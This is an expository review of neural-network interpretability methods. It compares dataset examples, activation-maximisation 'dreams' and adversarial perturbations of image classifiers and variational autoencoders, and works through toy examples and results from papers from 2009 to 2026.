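# Dreams and adversarial examples as probes of what neural networks represent

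## Latent directions and two ways to search for inputs that reveal them

Interpretability researchers use optimisation to construct dreams and adversarial examples, two kinds of input for studying what a trained neural network represents. A dream is an image, or sometimes a text, that makes one chosen quantity inside the network as large as possible. An adversarial example is a real input plus a small change that a search algorithm picks because it greatly alters the network's response. *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) introduced the method behind dreams. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) described adversarial examples and coined the term.

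### Encoders, latent vectors and directions

A network receives an image as a list of numbers, one brightness value for each pixel (three if the image is in colour). Each layer of the network computes a new list of numbers, its activations, from the list before it. The layers up to and including a chosen layer form a function f, called the encoder, that turns an image x into that layer's activations f(x). The list f(x) is the latent vector of x, and the space of all such vectors is the latent space. One of the networks that Szegedy and colleagues studied turns the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit into a latent vector with 400 entries.

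A unit is either a single neuron, which supplies one entry of the latent vector, or a channel. Convolutional networks slide the same small filter across every position of an image, and the neurons that share a filter form a channel. Researchers usually add up or average the activations of these neurons.

A latent direction is a vector v with one weight for each entry of the latent vector. The activation of an input x along that direction is the dot product v·f(x), which is the sum of the entries of f(x) after each is multiplied by its weight. If f(x) is (2, 0, 5) and v is (0.6, 0, 0.8), the activation is 1.2 + 4 = 5.2. A unit is the special case in which v has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so any method that works for directions also works for units. Directions are useful because a network may encode a property in a combination of units. Sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite another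 network's activations as a few active features, are now a common source of candidate directions.

What a latent direction can represent depends on how the network was trained. A classifier learns to assign labels, such as "dog" or "bridge", and its layers can discard anything that does not help to tell the labels apart. An autoencoder learns without labels. Training adjusts its encoder h and decoder g until g(h(x)) ≈ x, so that the decoder rebuilds the image from the latent vector alone. The latent vector therefore has to keep whatever the decoder needs, including details of position or lighting that a classifier could discard. (A variational autoencoder's encoder outputs a probability distribution over latent vectors.) Unlike a classifier, an autoencoder also lets a researcher check a direction v by moving the latent vector along it and looking at the image the decoder produces. That image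 depends on the decoder, though, while dreams and adversarial examples test which inputs change the encoder's output.

### Dataset examples

The simplest way to find out what a direction responds to is to run the encoder on many real images and look at the ones with the highest v·f(x), called dataset examples. Szegedy and colleagues took theirs from images the network had not been trained on.

Dataset examples are always natural and varied. An optimiser usually returns one extreme case, but a researcher searching a dataset can also look at images that activate the direction weakly or moderately, as Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) point out in *Feature Visualization*. Dataset examples can be ambiguous, however, because if the top image shows a bird on a branch, the unit may respond to the bird or to the branch. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) give this example in their survey, *Understanding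 Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, and add that the common habit of inspecting only the top nine images may reveal just one of several kinds of thing that activate the unit. The dataset may also contain nothing that activates it strongly. High-scoring images don't show how the network treats inputs unlike those in the dataset, a limit that Szegedy and colleagues stated just before they turned to adversarial examples.

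### Dreams

Erhan and colleagues saw no need to restrict the search to existing images. If the encoder is differentiable, an algorithm can build the input. The procedure is activation maximisation, also known as feature visualisation, and its product is the dream. In its usual form it solves

max over x of [ v·f(x) − R(x) ]

where R(x) is a penalty on images that look unnatural. The network's weights stay fixed. The search starts from an image of random noise and computes the gradient of the expression with respect to the pixels, which gives for every pixel the rate at which a slightly higher value would raise the score. It then moves all the pixels a small step along the gradient and repeats. Training uses the same machinery, backpropagation, to adjust the weights while the images stay fixed. In a lecture on the method, Fleuret, in *9.4. Optimizing inputs*, dreams the output "paper towel"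 of an image classifier in 250 such steps.

The search needs some limit on x, because for a linear direction a brighter copy of the same image always scores higher. Erhan and colleagues rescaled the image after every step to the average length of the images in the dataset, rather than using a penalty (the length of an image is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values). On modern classifiers, a search with only this constraint tends to end in high-frequency noise that excites the unit strongly but doesn't look like anything. Fleuret uses human height to explain why the input that gives the strongest evidence for a category can be one that almost never occurs in that category. A person three metres tall would be more likely to be a man than a person two metres tall would be, yet hardly any man is three metres tall.

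The search therefore needs an image prior, which is any constraint or learned model that keeps the optimised image close to natural images. One form is the penalty R(x), which may discourage extreme pixel values or large differences between neighbouring pixels (total variation). Another form shifts, rotates or rescales the image at random before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes can build up. A stronger prior uses a generator, a second network trained to produce realistic images, and optimises the generator's input instead of the pixels. Olah and colleagues arrange these options on a scale from unconstrained search to dataset examples. Images look more natural towards the dataset end, but it becomes harder to tell whether a detail came from the network under study or from the prior.

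The method has changed little. *SALVE* (2025) applies it to the features of a sparse autoencoder. It starts from noise, penalizes large pixel values and total variation, and randomly transforms the image at each step.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial search begins with a real image x and looks for a small change d. Szegedy and colleagues posed the problem for a classifier: find the shortest d for which the network gives x + d a chosen wrong label, with every pixel still in its permitted range. To probe a representation, the search can aim at the latent vector and ignore the label. This is a latent attack, and it has two versions:

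max over d of ‖f(x + d) − f(x)‖, with ‖d‖ ≤ ε

min over d of ‖f(x + d) − f(t)‖, with ‖d‖ ≤ ε

The bars denote length and ε is the budget. The first version pushes the latent vector as far as possible in any direction. The second pulls it towards the latent vector of a target image t. To study one direction v, a researcher can also maximise v·f(x + d) within the budget.

Fleuret's search changed a photograph of a Weimaraner, a breed of dog, by 1.02% of the image's length in pixel space, and the classifier AlexNet labelled the result "sundial". For a photograph of a desktop computer, a change of 0.27% switched the label to "desk". He then tried 1,000 random changes twice as long as the adversarial one, and none of them altered the label. The small adversarial change works because of its direction, which random changes almost never share.

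### The gradient that both searches follow

Let J be the table of rates at which each entry of f(x) changes with each pixel. The gradient of v·f(x) with respect to the pixels is then Jᵀv, and a dream climbs along it. The latent attack with a target descends on half the squared distance ½‖f(x + d) − f(t)‖², and the chain rule gives its direction of descent as Jᵀ(f(t) − f(x + d)). This is the dream's gradient again, with v replaced by the arrow from the current latent vector to the target. The attack without a target uses the arrow from f(x) to f(x + d) in the same way. (At d = 0 that arrow has length zero, so such an attack needs a small random push to get going.)

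The two probes differ in where the search starts and how far it may move from there. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019) writes feature visualisation as a change δ to a starting input x₀, the same form one would use for an adversarial attack. Nguyen and colleagues likewise note that activation maximisation easily produces adversarial examples if it starts from a real image.

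| | Dataset example | Dream | Adversarial example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | a collection of real images | noise | one real image |
| Goal | highest v·f(x) | highest v·f(x) − R(x) | f(x + d) far from f(x), or near a target |
| Budget | none; the search only ranks images | large; the result may lie anywhere | small; d stays shorter than ε |
| Constraint | every candidate is real | an image prior or a fixed length | pixel values stay in range |

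### A direction over three pixels

A toy example shows what the searches can and cannot reveal. Each image has three pixels, with values x₁, x₂ and x₃, and the direction's activation is x₁ + x₂ + 4x₃. The third pixel is 0 in every natural image, just as a corner pixel might be black in every photograph in a collection.

The natural image of length 1 with the highest activation is (0.71, 0.71, 0), which scores 1.41. A dream of length 1 with no image prior points along the weights, since a dot product is largest when the two vectors are parallel. It is (0.24, 0.24, 0.94) and scores 4.24, three times as much. The third pixel accounts for 16/18, or 89%, of the dream's squared length, so someone who looked at it would conclude that the direction is about the third pixel, even though that pixel never varies in the data.

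The third pixel also affects an adversarial search. Suppose the search starts from the natural image (0.5, 0.5, 0), which has an activation of 1. An unrestricted change of length 0.2 adds at most 0.2 × 4.24 = 0.85 to the activation. A change of the same length that keeps the image natural, with the third pixel at 0, adds at most 0.2 × 1.41 = 0.28. Requiring the image to stay natural therefore removes about two thirds of the apparent sensitivity.

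The dream is accurate, since the weight really is 4 and would affect the response if a camera had a faulty corner pixel. But directions with weights (1, 1, 0) or (1, 1, −4) would respond to every natural image exactly as this one does, so the dream reveals a property of the network that doesn't affect its behaviour on natural images.

In a variation on the example, dataset examples are less informative than dreams. Suppose that the first two pixels are always equal in natural images, just as the bird and the branch always appear together. The weights (2, 0, 4) then give every natural image the same activation as (1, 1, 4), and the top dataset examples show both pixels bright in either case. The dreams differ, because the dream for (2, 0, 4) is (0.45, 0, 0.89), in which the second pixel is dark. Olah and colleagues' main argument for optimisation is that it can separate what causes an activation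 from what merely accompanies the cause. It can do so here because it is not restricted to natural images, which is also why the dream is misleading at the third pixel.

An image prior is supposed to remove the fault and keep the benefit, but in the example the result depends heavily on which prior one picks. With the penalty ½(x₁² + x₂² + x₃²) and no fixed length, the best image for the original weights is (1, 1, 4). It has the same proportions as before, so penalizing overall brightness does not reduce the third pixel relative to the others. If the penalty on that pixel is made a hundred times heavier, because the pixel never varies in the data, the best image becomes (1, 1, 0.04). This image describes natural behaviour well but hides the weight on the third pixel.

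Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, address this conflict by looking for a distribution of images that activates a feature to a required average level while departing as little as possible from the distribution p(x) of natural images. The solution is proportional to p(x)·exp(β s(x)), where s(x) is the feature's activation and β sets how strongly it counts. In the toy case, an image with a bright third pixel has p(x) = 0, so its probability stays zero however large β becomes. In practice, p(x) is unknown, so a learned model of images has to approximate it.

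### How an unused pixel can carry a large weight

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, show how training can leave a weight of 4 on a pixel that carries no information. Networks start with random weights, and training changes a first-layer weight in proportion to the input that arrives through it. If that input is always 0, the weight keeps its random initial value. The same holds for any direction in pixel space along which the data do not vary.

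They prove that such leftovers, which a real network spreads over hundreds of directions rather than the toy example's one pixel, add up. Suppose a network has one hidden layer of m neurons and d input pixels, and the data leave ℓ of the d dimensions unused. With high probability, at an input that activates k of the neurons, the part of the gradient along the unused dimensions is at least √(kℓ/2md) long. If half the neurons are active and half the dimensions are unused, that is about 0.35 for a network of any size. When the unused dimensions greatly outnumber the neurons, there is also a small change along them that flips the network's answer. Starting from smaller random weights, or penalising large weights during training, reduces the effect. The proof covers only shallow networks and data that lie exactly in a flat subspace, but real image collections come close to lying in one. In MNIST,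 the standard set of handwritten digits with 784 pixels, 86 directions account for 90% of the variance.

Measurements on trained networks agree with this account, at least for adversarial examples. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) reports that on synthetic data nearly all adversarial changes lay within 20° of the directions that lead straight out of the data. Angles alone are weak evidence, since almost any vector in a high-dimensional space is nearly perpendicular to a small subspace. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) provides stronger evidence by splitting each change into a part that stays among natural images and a part that leaves them. In all three cases tested, the part that stays contributed only a tiny share of the effect.

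Real networks, unlike the toy case, are not linear. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) argued that they behave linearly enough for the simple sum to explain their vulnerability, because many small changes, each matched to the sign of a weight, add up to a large one. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption and found that networks were less linear along adversarial directions than along random ones, the opposite of what it predicts. A figure such as 0.85 is therefore only a first estimate for a real encoder. The gradient changes as the input moves, and a long search from noise has more opportunity than a short one from a photograph to reach regions where the encoder behaves in ways no natural image would elicit.

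An optimised input can therefore reveal either of two facts about the network. It may show what the direction encodes in practice, more cleanly than any photograph could, as with the pixel that went dark. Or it may show how the network behaves on inputs unlike any it was trained on, as with the pixel that lit up. A researcher cannot tell which from the picture alone. We could tell in the three-pixel case because we knew the weights and the data completely, but for a real encoder researchers have to run experiments to find out.

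## The first experiments: units of early autoencoders and random directions, 2009 to 2013

The first hidden units for which researchers generated dreams were in networks trained without labels, so there was no list of categories to suggest what a unit represented. Researchers inferred this from the images, real or optimised, that activated the unit most. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues cast doubt on this method by showing that it worked just as well for random directions.

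### Dreams from small unsupervised networks

Erhan and colleagues generated dreams for units in two kinds of network, each with three hidden layers. One was a stacked denoising autoencoder, in which each layer learns to reconstruct a clean input from a partly corrupted copy. The other was a deep belief network, whose layers learn a probability distribution over their inputs, so it can also generate new images. They trained the networks separately on 2.5 million distorted handwritten digits of 28 × 28 pixels and on 100,000 patches of 12 × 12 pixels cut from natural images.

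The search maximised the weighted sum of inputs that a unit receives, with the length of the image fixed, and stopped when the sum no longer rose much. For a first-layer unit, this sum is linear in the pixels, so the dream just displays the unit's weights, as in the three-pixel example. Optimisation shows more than the weights only for units in the second layer and above.

The dreams grew more complex with depth. The autoencoder's first-layer weights for natural patches looked like short, oriented edges, while dreams from its second and third layers included corners. For digits, some third-layer dreams looked like distorted digits. The deep belief network's first-layer weights for natural patches lacked clean edges, and Erhan and colleagues remark that they might have dismissed the network as a bad model based on those weights. But its second-layer dreams showed both edges and gratings.

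They ran the search from nine random starts for each unit and kept the image with the highest activation. Most starts led to roughly the same pattern, with similar peak activations. This surprised them, because a third-layer unit is a highly nonlinear function of the pixels and could have had many separate peaks. When they fed each dream back into the network, it usually activated its own unit more strongly than the others.

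This agreement suggests that each unit had one dominant preferred pattern among images of that length. It is weaker evidence of what the unit represents, because a nearly linear unit would also produce agreement, since a linear function has only one maximum among images of a fixed length. The dreams were also not possible photographs or scans, because Erhan and colleagues let pixel values leave the range of real images. They did this because keeping the digits within that range gave worse results.

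Erhan and colleagues fixed one unit of the deep belief network to "on" and drew samples from the network, which gave them more natural images to compare with the dreams. The samples looked like whole digits, whereas the dreams looked more like parts of digits. Erhan and colleagues suggest that the dreams may describe the unit more accurately, because many other units help to shape a complete sample.

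When they enlarged the natural patches to 20 × 20 pixels, different starting points no longer led to a single best image. They doubted that a simple picture of a higher-layer unit would exist for still larger images, though they thought convolutional networks might help. Later work on larger images added image priors. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) did so because earlier dreams had been hard to recognise.

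### A face unit from unlabelled video

Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, trained a sparse autoencoder with a billion weights on 10 million colour images of 200 × 200 pixels, each a frame from a different YouTube video. Training took three days on 1,000 machines. The network had nine layers, made of three repeats of the same stage. Each stage filtered small regions of its input, pooled neighbouring filter responses so that small shifts mattered less, and normalised local contrast. Training penalised both errors in rebuilding the input and pooled activity, which favoured representing each image with few active groups of features.

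To look for a face unit, they assembled 37,000 test images, of which 13,026 showed faces. For each unit, they tried 20 activation thresholds and recorded how accurately the best one separated faces from other images. The best unit reached 81.7% accuracy. Answering "no face" every time would score 64.8%. The best unit made about half as many errors as that, but still misclassified about 6,800 images.

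| Detector | Accuracy on faces |
|---|---|
| Always answer "no face" | 64.8% |
| Best unit of the same network before training | 67.0% |
| Best unit in the first layer | 71.0% |
| Best unit after training without face images | 72.5% |
| Best of 100,000 image patches used as linear filters | 74.0% |
| Best unit of the trained network | 81.7% |

Picking the best of many units inflates a score, but it put the untrained network only about two points above the trivial rule. Le and colleagues also trained the network after using a standard face detector to remove every image that contained a face. The best unit's accuracy was nine points lower, so its selectivity depended on having faces in the training data. Picking the best unit in the same way gave an accuracy of about 75% for cat faces and about 77% for human bodies. The best linear filter reached about 68% on both.

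Le and colleagues then displayed the 48 test images that activated the face unit most, next to a dream of the same unit, and concluded from both that the unit had learned the concept of a face. They had chosen the unit because it scored faces highly in this same test set, so its top images were almost bound to be faces. The dream was a more independent check. It used no test images and its only constraint was a fixed length, so a face in it could not come from the choice of test images or from an image prior. However, Le and colleagues noted that the search that produces a dream can get stuck at a local optimum.

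### Adversarial examples for networks built on autoencoders

Szegedy and colleagues included this network in their search for adversarial examples. They kept its weights fixed and trained a classifier on its last layer to separate cars from everything else. Small changes to randomly chosen photographs of cars then made the classifier miss the cars.

They gave more detail for a smaller network, a sparse autoencoder with 400 latent units trained on handwritten digits. A final layer, trained with labels while the encoder stayed fixed, classified the digit from the latent vector. The search approximated the smallest change that would produce a given wrong label by minimising a weighted sum of the change's size and the classifier's error with respect to that label.

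An average adversarial change of 0.086 per pixel (root mean square, with pixel values from 0 to 1) reduced this network's accuracy on its training digits to zero, while random noise of 0.1 caused errors on only 0.8% of the digits. Smaller adversarial changes, 0.058 and 0.065, did the same to two deeper networks trained entirely with labels. The autoencoder's advantage is modest, and it is hard to attribute to learning without labels, because a linear classifier on raw pixels with a strong penalty on large weights required a change of 0.14. However, that classifier got 20% of unaltered test digits wrong, compared with 1.9% for the network built on the autoencoder.

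These attacks targeted a label, but they also probe the latent space, because the final layer is so simple. It gives each digit k a score wₖ·f(x) + bₖ and picks the highest. To turn a 3 into an 8, the change d must satisfy

(w₈ − w₃)·f(x + d) > b₃ − b₈

so the attack has to raise the activation along the latent direction w₈ − w₃. It shows that small pixel changes can push a latent vector across a boundary along this direction. The label alone does not reveal how far the vector travelled, and if it started close to the boundary it may hardly have moved.

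To test whether each network has its own accidental weak spots, Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks of the same design on separate halves of the digit data. Adversarial examples made for one network gave the other an error rate of only 5.9%. When the researchers enlarged the changes from about 0.06 to 0.1 per pixel, the error rate rose to 43%, while random noise of that size produced less than 3%. Part of the weakness must therefore come from something the networks share, such as their design or the statistics of handwritten digits.

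They also calculated an upper limit on how much each layer of AlexNet could amplify a change in its input. The limits for the eight layers range from 2.75 to 11, and their product is about 790,000. A limit this large allows tiny changes to grow enormously, but it does not prove that any do.

### The argument from random directions

Le and colleagues compared their face unit with untrained units and linear filters, but not with mixtures of units from the same trained layer. Szegedy and colleagues made that comparison, which led to their paper's other main finding. They collected dataset examples for single units and for random directions in two networks, AlexNet and a convolutional network trained on digits, and compared the rows of images by eye.

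The rows for single units and for random directions looked equally meaningful. One unit in the digit network seemed to respond to a "lower round stroke", and one random direction to a "lower left loop". Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the meaningful information in the higher layers is in the space as a whole, not in individual units.

Their result supports a more general argument about evidence:

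1. Researchers infer that a direction represents a property because its top images share that property.
2. The top images of random directions share recognisable properties about as often as those of units do.
3. Training did not single out a random direction, so there is no reason to think that the network uses it as a variable of its own.
4. Coherent top images are therefore about as likely whether or not the network uses the direction, and they cannot show that it does.

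The claim that the network does not use a random direction need only mean that training gave the direction no special role. Activity along almost any direction still has some effect on later layers, because they respond to mixtures of units. A random direction could also be coherent only because it happens to resemble a single meaningful unit, but close resemblance is unlikely in a wide layer. In 256 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and a given unit is typically about 0.06, where 1 would mean that they coincide.

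A direction without a role can still have coherent top images. Suppose, for example, that a network places all images of the digit 2 near the latent vector (3, 1), all 5s near (1, 3) and all 0s near (−2, −2). Along the arbitrary direction (0.6, 0.8), the 5s score 3.0, the 2s score 2.6 and the 0s score −2.8. The top images are all 5s, so the direction looks like a detector for the digit 5, even though the 2s score almost as high. Along (0.8, −0.6), the top images are all 2s. The top images are coherent because the network has grouped similar images together, and one group lies furthest along whichever direction is chosen.

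The evidence supports a narrower conclusion than the one Szegedy and colleagues drew. If checking for coherent top images cannot separate the directions a network uses from those it does not, it also cannot show that units have no special role. Showing this would require a test on which the directions the network uses score better than random ones.

### Do people see patterns in any small set?

Szegedy and colleagues themselves judged what the images had in common. The slides for a 2014 reading group at Carnegie Mellon University, *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers*, point out that people are very good at finding a theme in unrelated things, and raise the question of how much meaning they would find in an equally large set of randomly chosen images. Some of the original captions seem to support this concern, because a description with an "or" in it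 can fit a great many digits. One unit supposedly responds to an "upper round stroke, or lower straight stroke", and one random direction to an "upper straight stroke, or lower round stroke".

The slides cite an experiment by Zhu, Rogers and Gibson (2009), in *Human Rademacher Complexity*. Students tried to learn two categories from words or shapes labelled A or B, not knowing that the labels were random. With five items, nine out of ten students offered a rule, such as whether the word contained the letter T. With forty items, about half recognised that the labels were random. Each row in the digit experiment held about ten images, much closer to the number at which most students invented a rule. But the students had been told that two categories existed, which encouraged them to find a rule.

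If the objection is right, it undermines the idea that random directions carry real meaning. Interpreting units from their top images would still be unreliable, because the same human tendency would make a meaningless unit look coherent.

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ran the missing control on text. BERT is a language model that turns each sentence into a vector with 768 entries. Two annotators judged whether each set of ten sentences had a common pattern. Some sets held the top sentences for a neuron, some held the top sentences for a random direction, and some held sentences drawn at random. The annotators did not know whether a set held top sentences or random ones.

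| Source of the ten sentences | Both found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single neuron (25 sets) | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Random direction (33 sets) | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| Random draw (29 sets) | 14% | 38% | 48% |

The objection is partly right. At least one annotator saw a pattern in 52% of the random draws, so a single person's judgement is poor evidence. When both annotators had to agree, the figure fell to 14%, far below that for top sentences, so pattern-seeking cannot explain most of the coherence. Even with this control, random directions look as meaningful as neurons, at least in this layer of BERT.

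The experiment also shows that real coherence can mislead. One neuron's top sentences were about the meaning of songs in a collection of online questions, dated historical events in Wikipedia, and people taking out documents or devices in novels. Across four collections, the annotated neurons showed 2.5 distinct patterns on average. Bolukbasi and colleagues trace this mainly to the same geometry as in the digit example. BERT places similar sentences close together, and each collection occupies its own region, so the sentences furthest along a given direction differ between collections. They found some directions along which the frequency of a word changed steadily, so a stable meaning is possible, but one collection's top sentences are not enough to establish it. Later experiments on images tested whether such pictures help people predict a unit's response.

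### Whether units are special after all

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) introduced a more discriminating test in *Network Dissection*. They used images in which people had outlined objects, parts, materials, textures and colours, rather than judging units by eye. For each unit, they marked the image regions where its activation was in the top 0.5% and measured how well these regions overlapped with each labelled concept. A unit counted as a detector if the shared area exceeded 4% of the combined area, which is a lenient standard.

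They applied this to 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise places. They then rotated the latent space at random, so that each new axis was a mixture of the old units, and repeated the count. The number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%, and smaller rotations caused smaller drops. A later layer could undo the rotation exactly, so no information was lost and the difference came entirely from the choice of axes.

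This result contradicts the claim that units are no better than random directions, but it is compatible with the original observation. The ten images that most activate a random direction may all come from one group and look coherent, even though its strong activations across a whole dataset match no single concept on the list. Bau and colleagues' score covers far more images and counts only concepts that people had labeled.

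Networks may align their representations with individual units because most layers apply an activation function to each unit separately, for example by setting negative values to zero. This treats the unit axes differently from all other directions. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) repeated the rotation test on later image classifiers. Rotation reduced the number of interpretable units in an ordinary ResNet-50, but not in layers without an activation function, and in one such network the number rose. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) supports the same explanation by changing the activation functions to single out a different set of axes, which made the activations cluster around those axes instead.

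Separately trained networks also tend to arrive at similar units. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) found that the axes of image networks with different random starting weights matched more closely than expected by chance. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves, for an idealised case, that if sufficiently small networks solve a sufficiently hard task and match each other up to a linear transformation in adjacent layers, they must also match unit by unit. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) found that language models' axes matched one another better than randomly rotated axes did, but less well than the best possible choice of axes.

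None of this shows that the network relies on a unit for the concept that unit matches. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) treats that as a separate question. It cites an earlier finding that removing units selective for one class reduced overall accuracy no more than removing other units. Testing reliance requires changing or deleting the unit's activity and measuring the effect on the network's output.

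Units are not necessarily the best directions to study, either. A layer may hold more features than it has dimensions, a condition called superposition, in which case they cannot each have their own unit. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) compared 100 randomly chosen neurons of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet with 100 directions found by a sparse autoencoder, and rated the learned directions significantly more interpretable.

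Even so, learned directions need the same control as units. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) restricted the directions or activation patterns of sparse autoencoders to random values. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test that edits features and measures the effect on the model, the restricted versions scored 0.73 and the trained ones 0.72. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) warn that a feature can be easy to describe in words without being used by the network.

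## Small input changes that redirect a variational autoencoder

The label attacks of 2013 did not show how far a latent vector had moved. Researchers can see this with an autoencoder, because its decoder turns the displaced vector back into an image. From 2016 on, several groups altered the inputs to variational autoencoders (VAEs) to make them reconstruct a different image from the one they had received.

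### The VAE objective

For each entry of the latent vector (a latent, for short), a VAE's encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. Together these define a normal distribution q(z|x) over latent vectors. The decoder receives a vector z drawn at random from it and outputs a distribution p(x|z) over images. Training maximises the following quantity, averaged over the training images:

E[log p(x|z)] − β·KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

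The first term is high when the decoder gives the original image a high probability, so it rewards accurate reconstruction. The KL term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the encoder's distribution differs from a fixed prior p(z), usually a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every latent. For a single latent, the divergence is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). If μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every image, the divergence is 0 and the latent carries no information about the image. If μ = 2 and σ = 0.1, the latent specifies a value precisely and the divergence is about 3.8.

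The number β sets how heavily the objective penalises that information. At β = 1, as in the original VAE, the objective is a lower bound on log p(x), the log-probability that the whole model gives to the image. Researchers introduced higher values hoping that each latent would represent one recognisable property, such as hair colour, but higher values also lose detail. Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak (2021), in *Diagnosing Vulnerability of Variational Auto-Encoders to Adversarial Attacks*, trained VAEs on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothes, and measured an average divergence of 15.1 at β = 1 and 3.9 at β = 10. At a divergence of 3.9, the latents carry at most enough information to tell about 50 equally likely images apart (e^3.9 ≈ 49).

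### Aiming at another image's latent vector

Tabacof, Tavares and Valle (2016), in *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders*, set out to change an image slightly so that a VAE would reconstruct a completely different one. Their search solves

min over d of Δ(z_a, z_t) + C‖d‖, with L ≤ x + d ≤ U

where z_a is the latent representation of the changed image x + d, z_t is that of the target image, and L and U are the limits on pixel values. There is no fixed budget for the change. Instead, the constant C makes every increase in its length costly, so a large C keeps d small and a small C lets the search get closer to the target.

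They used the KL divergence between the two latent distributions as Δ. If both have the same σ, each latent contributes (μ_a − μ_t)²/2σ². A gap of 0.3 between the means contributes 4.5 where σ = 0.1 but only 0.045 where σ = 1, so the search concentrates on the latents that the encoder specifies most precisely. For ordinary autoencoders, which have no σ, plain distance was enough.

They had first tried to bring the decoder's output close to the target image, but that only blurred the reconstruction. Matching the latent representations worked better. The failure of the first attack is weak evidence that the output is robust, because the gradient has to pass back through both the decoder and the encoder and may shrink on the way. *Revealing Hidden Vulnerabilities in Autoencoders through Gradient Signal Restoration* (2025) looks for weaknesses hidden by this shrinkage.

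Tabacof and colleagues attacked a VAE with 20 latents trained on MNIST digits and one with 100 latents trained on SVHN, a set of colour photographs of house numbers. They picked 25 pairs of original and target images at random and ran the search for each pair with 100 values of C, from 2⁻²⁰ to 2²⁰. They then plotted the size of the input change against the remaining distance between the reconstruction and the target. They did not define a successful attack, because an autoencoder produces no label that could flip.

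The points for each pair lay close to a straight line, which flattened out once the latent representation essentially matched the target's. Every gain required a proportional increase in distortion, whereas Tabacof and colleagues had hoped for a sudden drop, where a little more distortion would switch the reconstruction to the target. A roughly linear encoder and decoder would produce this line, because if a change d moves the reconstruction to the target, half of d moves it halfway. VAEs were slightly harder to attack than ordinary autoencoders, and the digit models were much harder to attack than the house-number models. With hand-picked values of C, some attacked images still resembled the original while their reconstructions approached the target. But changes of the size that fools a classifier left the reconstructions almost unchanged.

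In the same experiment on classifiers, the probability of the wrong label jumped suddenly as the distortion grew. Tabacof and colleagues then converted the probabilities to logits, log(p/(1 − p)), which undoes the classifier's last step. The logits changed in proportion to the distortion, as the reconstructions had. Equal steps in the logit can produce a jump in probability. Raising the wrong label's logit from −3 to −1, 1 and 3 raises its probability from 5% to 27%, 73% and 95%, with most of the increase in the middle step.

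Autoencoders are therefore harder to attack partly because the attack has to make the model reproduce a whole target image. A classifier attack only has to raise one class's score above another's, wherever the latent vector ends up.

### Resistance scores for recurrent models

In *Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders*, Gondim-Ribeiro, Tabacof and Valle (2018) turned the plots into a score, the area under the curve of remaining distance against distortion. They scaled both axes from 0 to 1, with 1 on the distortion axis equal to the distance between the original and the target, and multiplied the area by 100. A score of 100 means the reconstruction never approached the target. If the curve fell in a straight line to zero and stayed there, a score of 25 would mean the attack had to change the input by half the distance to the target image, which would be obvious to anyone looking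 at it.

They compared ordinary VAEs with DRAW, a recurrent VAE that builds its reconstruction over several steps and can use attention to focus on part of the image. The table gives average scores over digits, house numbers and faces, with 20 image pairs from each dataset.

| Model | Attack on the latent representation | Attack on the output |
|---|---|---|
| VAE, fully connected | 25 | 27 |
| VAE, convolutional | 27 | 33 |
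| DRAW, 1 step, no attention | 19 | 27 |
| DRAW, 1 step, attention | 33 | 37 |
| DRAW, 16 steps, no attention | 75 | 26 |
| DRAW, 16 steps, attention | 95 | 47 |

Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues concluded that both recurrence and attention made DRAW more resistant, but the separate columns support a more limited claim for recurrence. Without attention, going from 1 step to 16 raised the score from 19 to 75 against latent attacks but left it almost unchanged against output attacks. A model that resists latent attacks may still be vulnerable to output attacks, and an attacker can choose the more effective method, so the lower score in each row is the better guide. By that measure, the full DRAW model scores 47, not 95.

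### Steep encoders and noisy latents

Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders*, worked out which properties of an encoder protect it. They call a VAE r-robust to an input change if the new reconstruction is more likely than not to stay within distance r of the original one. The definition needs a probability because the encoder's random draw makes every reconstruction slightly different. For small changes, they prove that a VAE tolerates any change shorter than

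(smallest σ) × Φ⁻¹(p) / ‖Jμ‖

Here p is the probability that the reconstruction stays within r when only the encoder's noise disturbs it. Φ⁻¹ converts this probability into a number of standard deviations (0 for 50%, 1 for 84%). Jμ is the encoder's Jacobian, a table of how fast each latent mean changes with each pixel, and ‖Jμ‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If the smallest σ is 0.1, p is 84% and ‖Jμ‖ is 5, the guaranteed margin is 0.1 × 1/5 = 0.02.

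So an encoder is safer if its means change less when the pixels change and its latents are noisier, as long as the noise does not ruin the reconstruction. Camuto and colleagues tested the effect of noise by training digit models with a constant added to σ, and models with larger constants tolerated larger input changes. The formula ignores any effect of the attack on σ. Their experiments support this simplification, since the attacks did most of their damage by changing the means.

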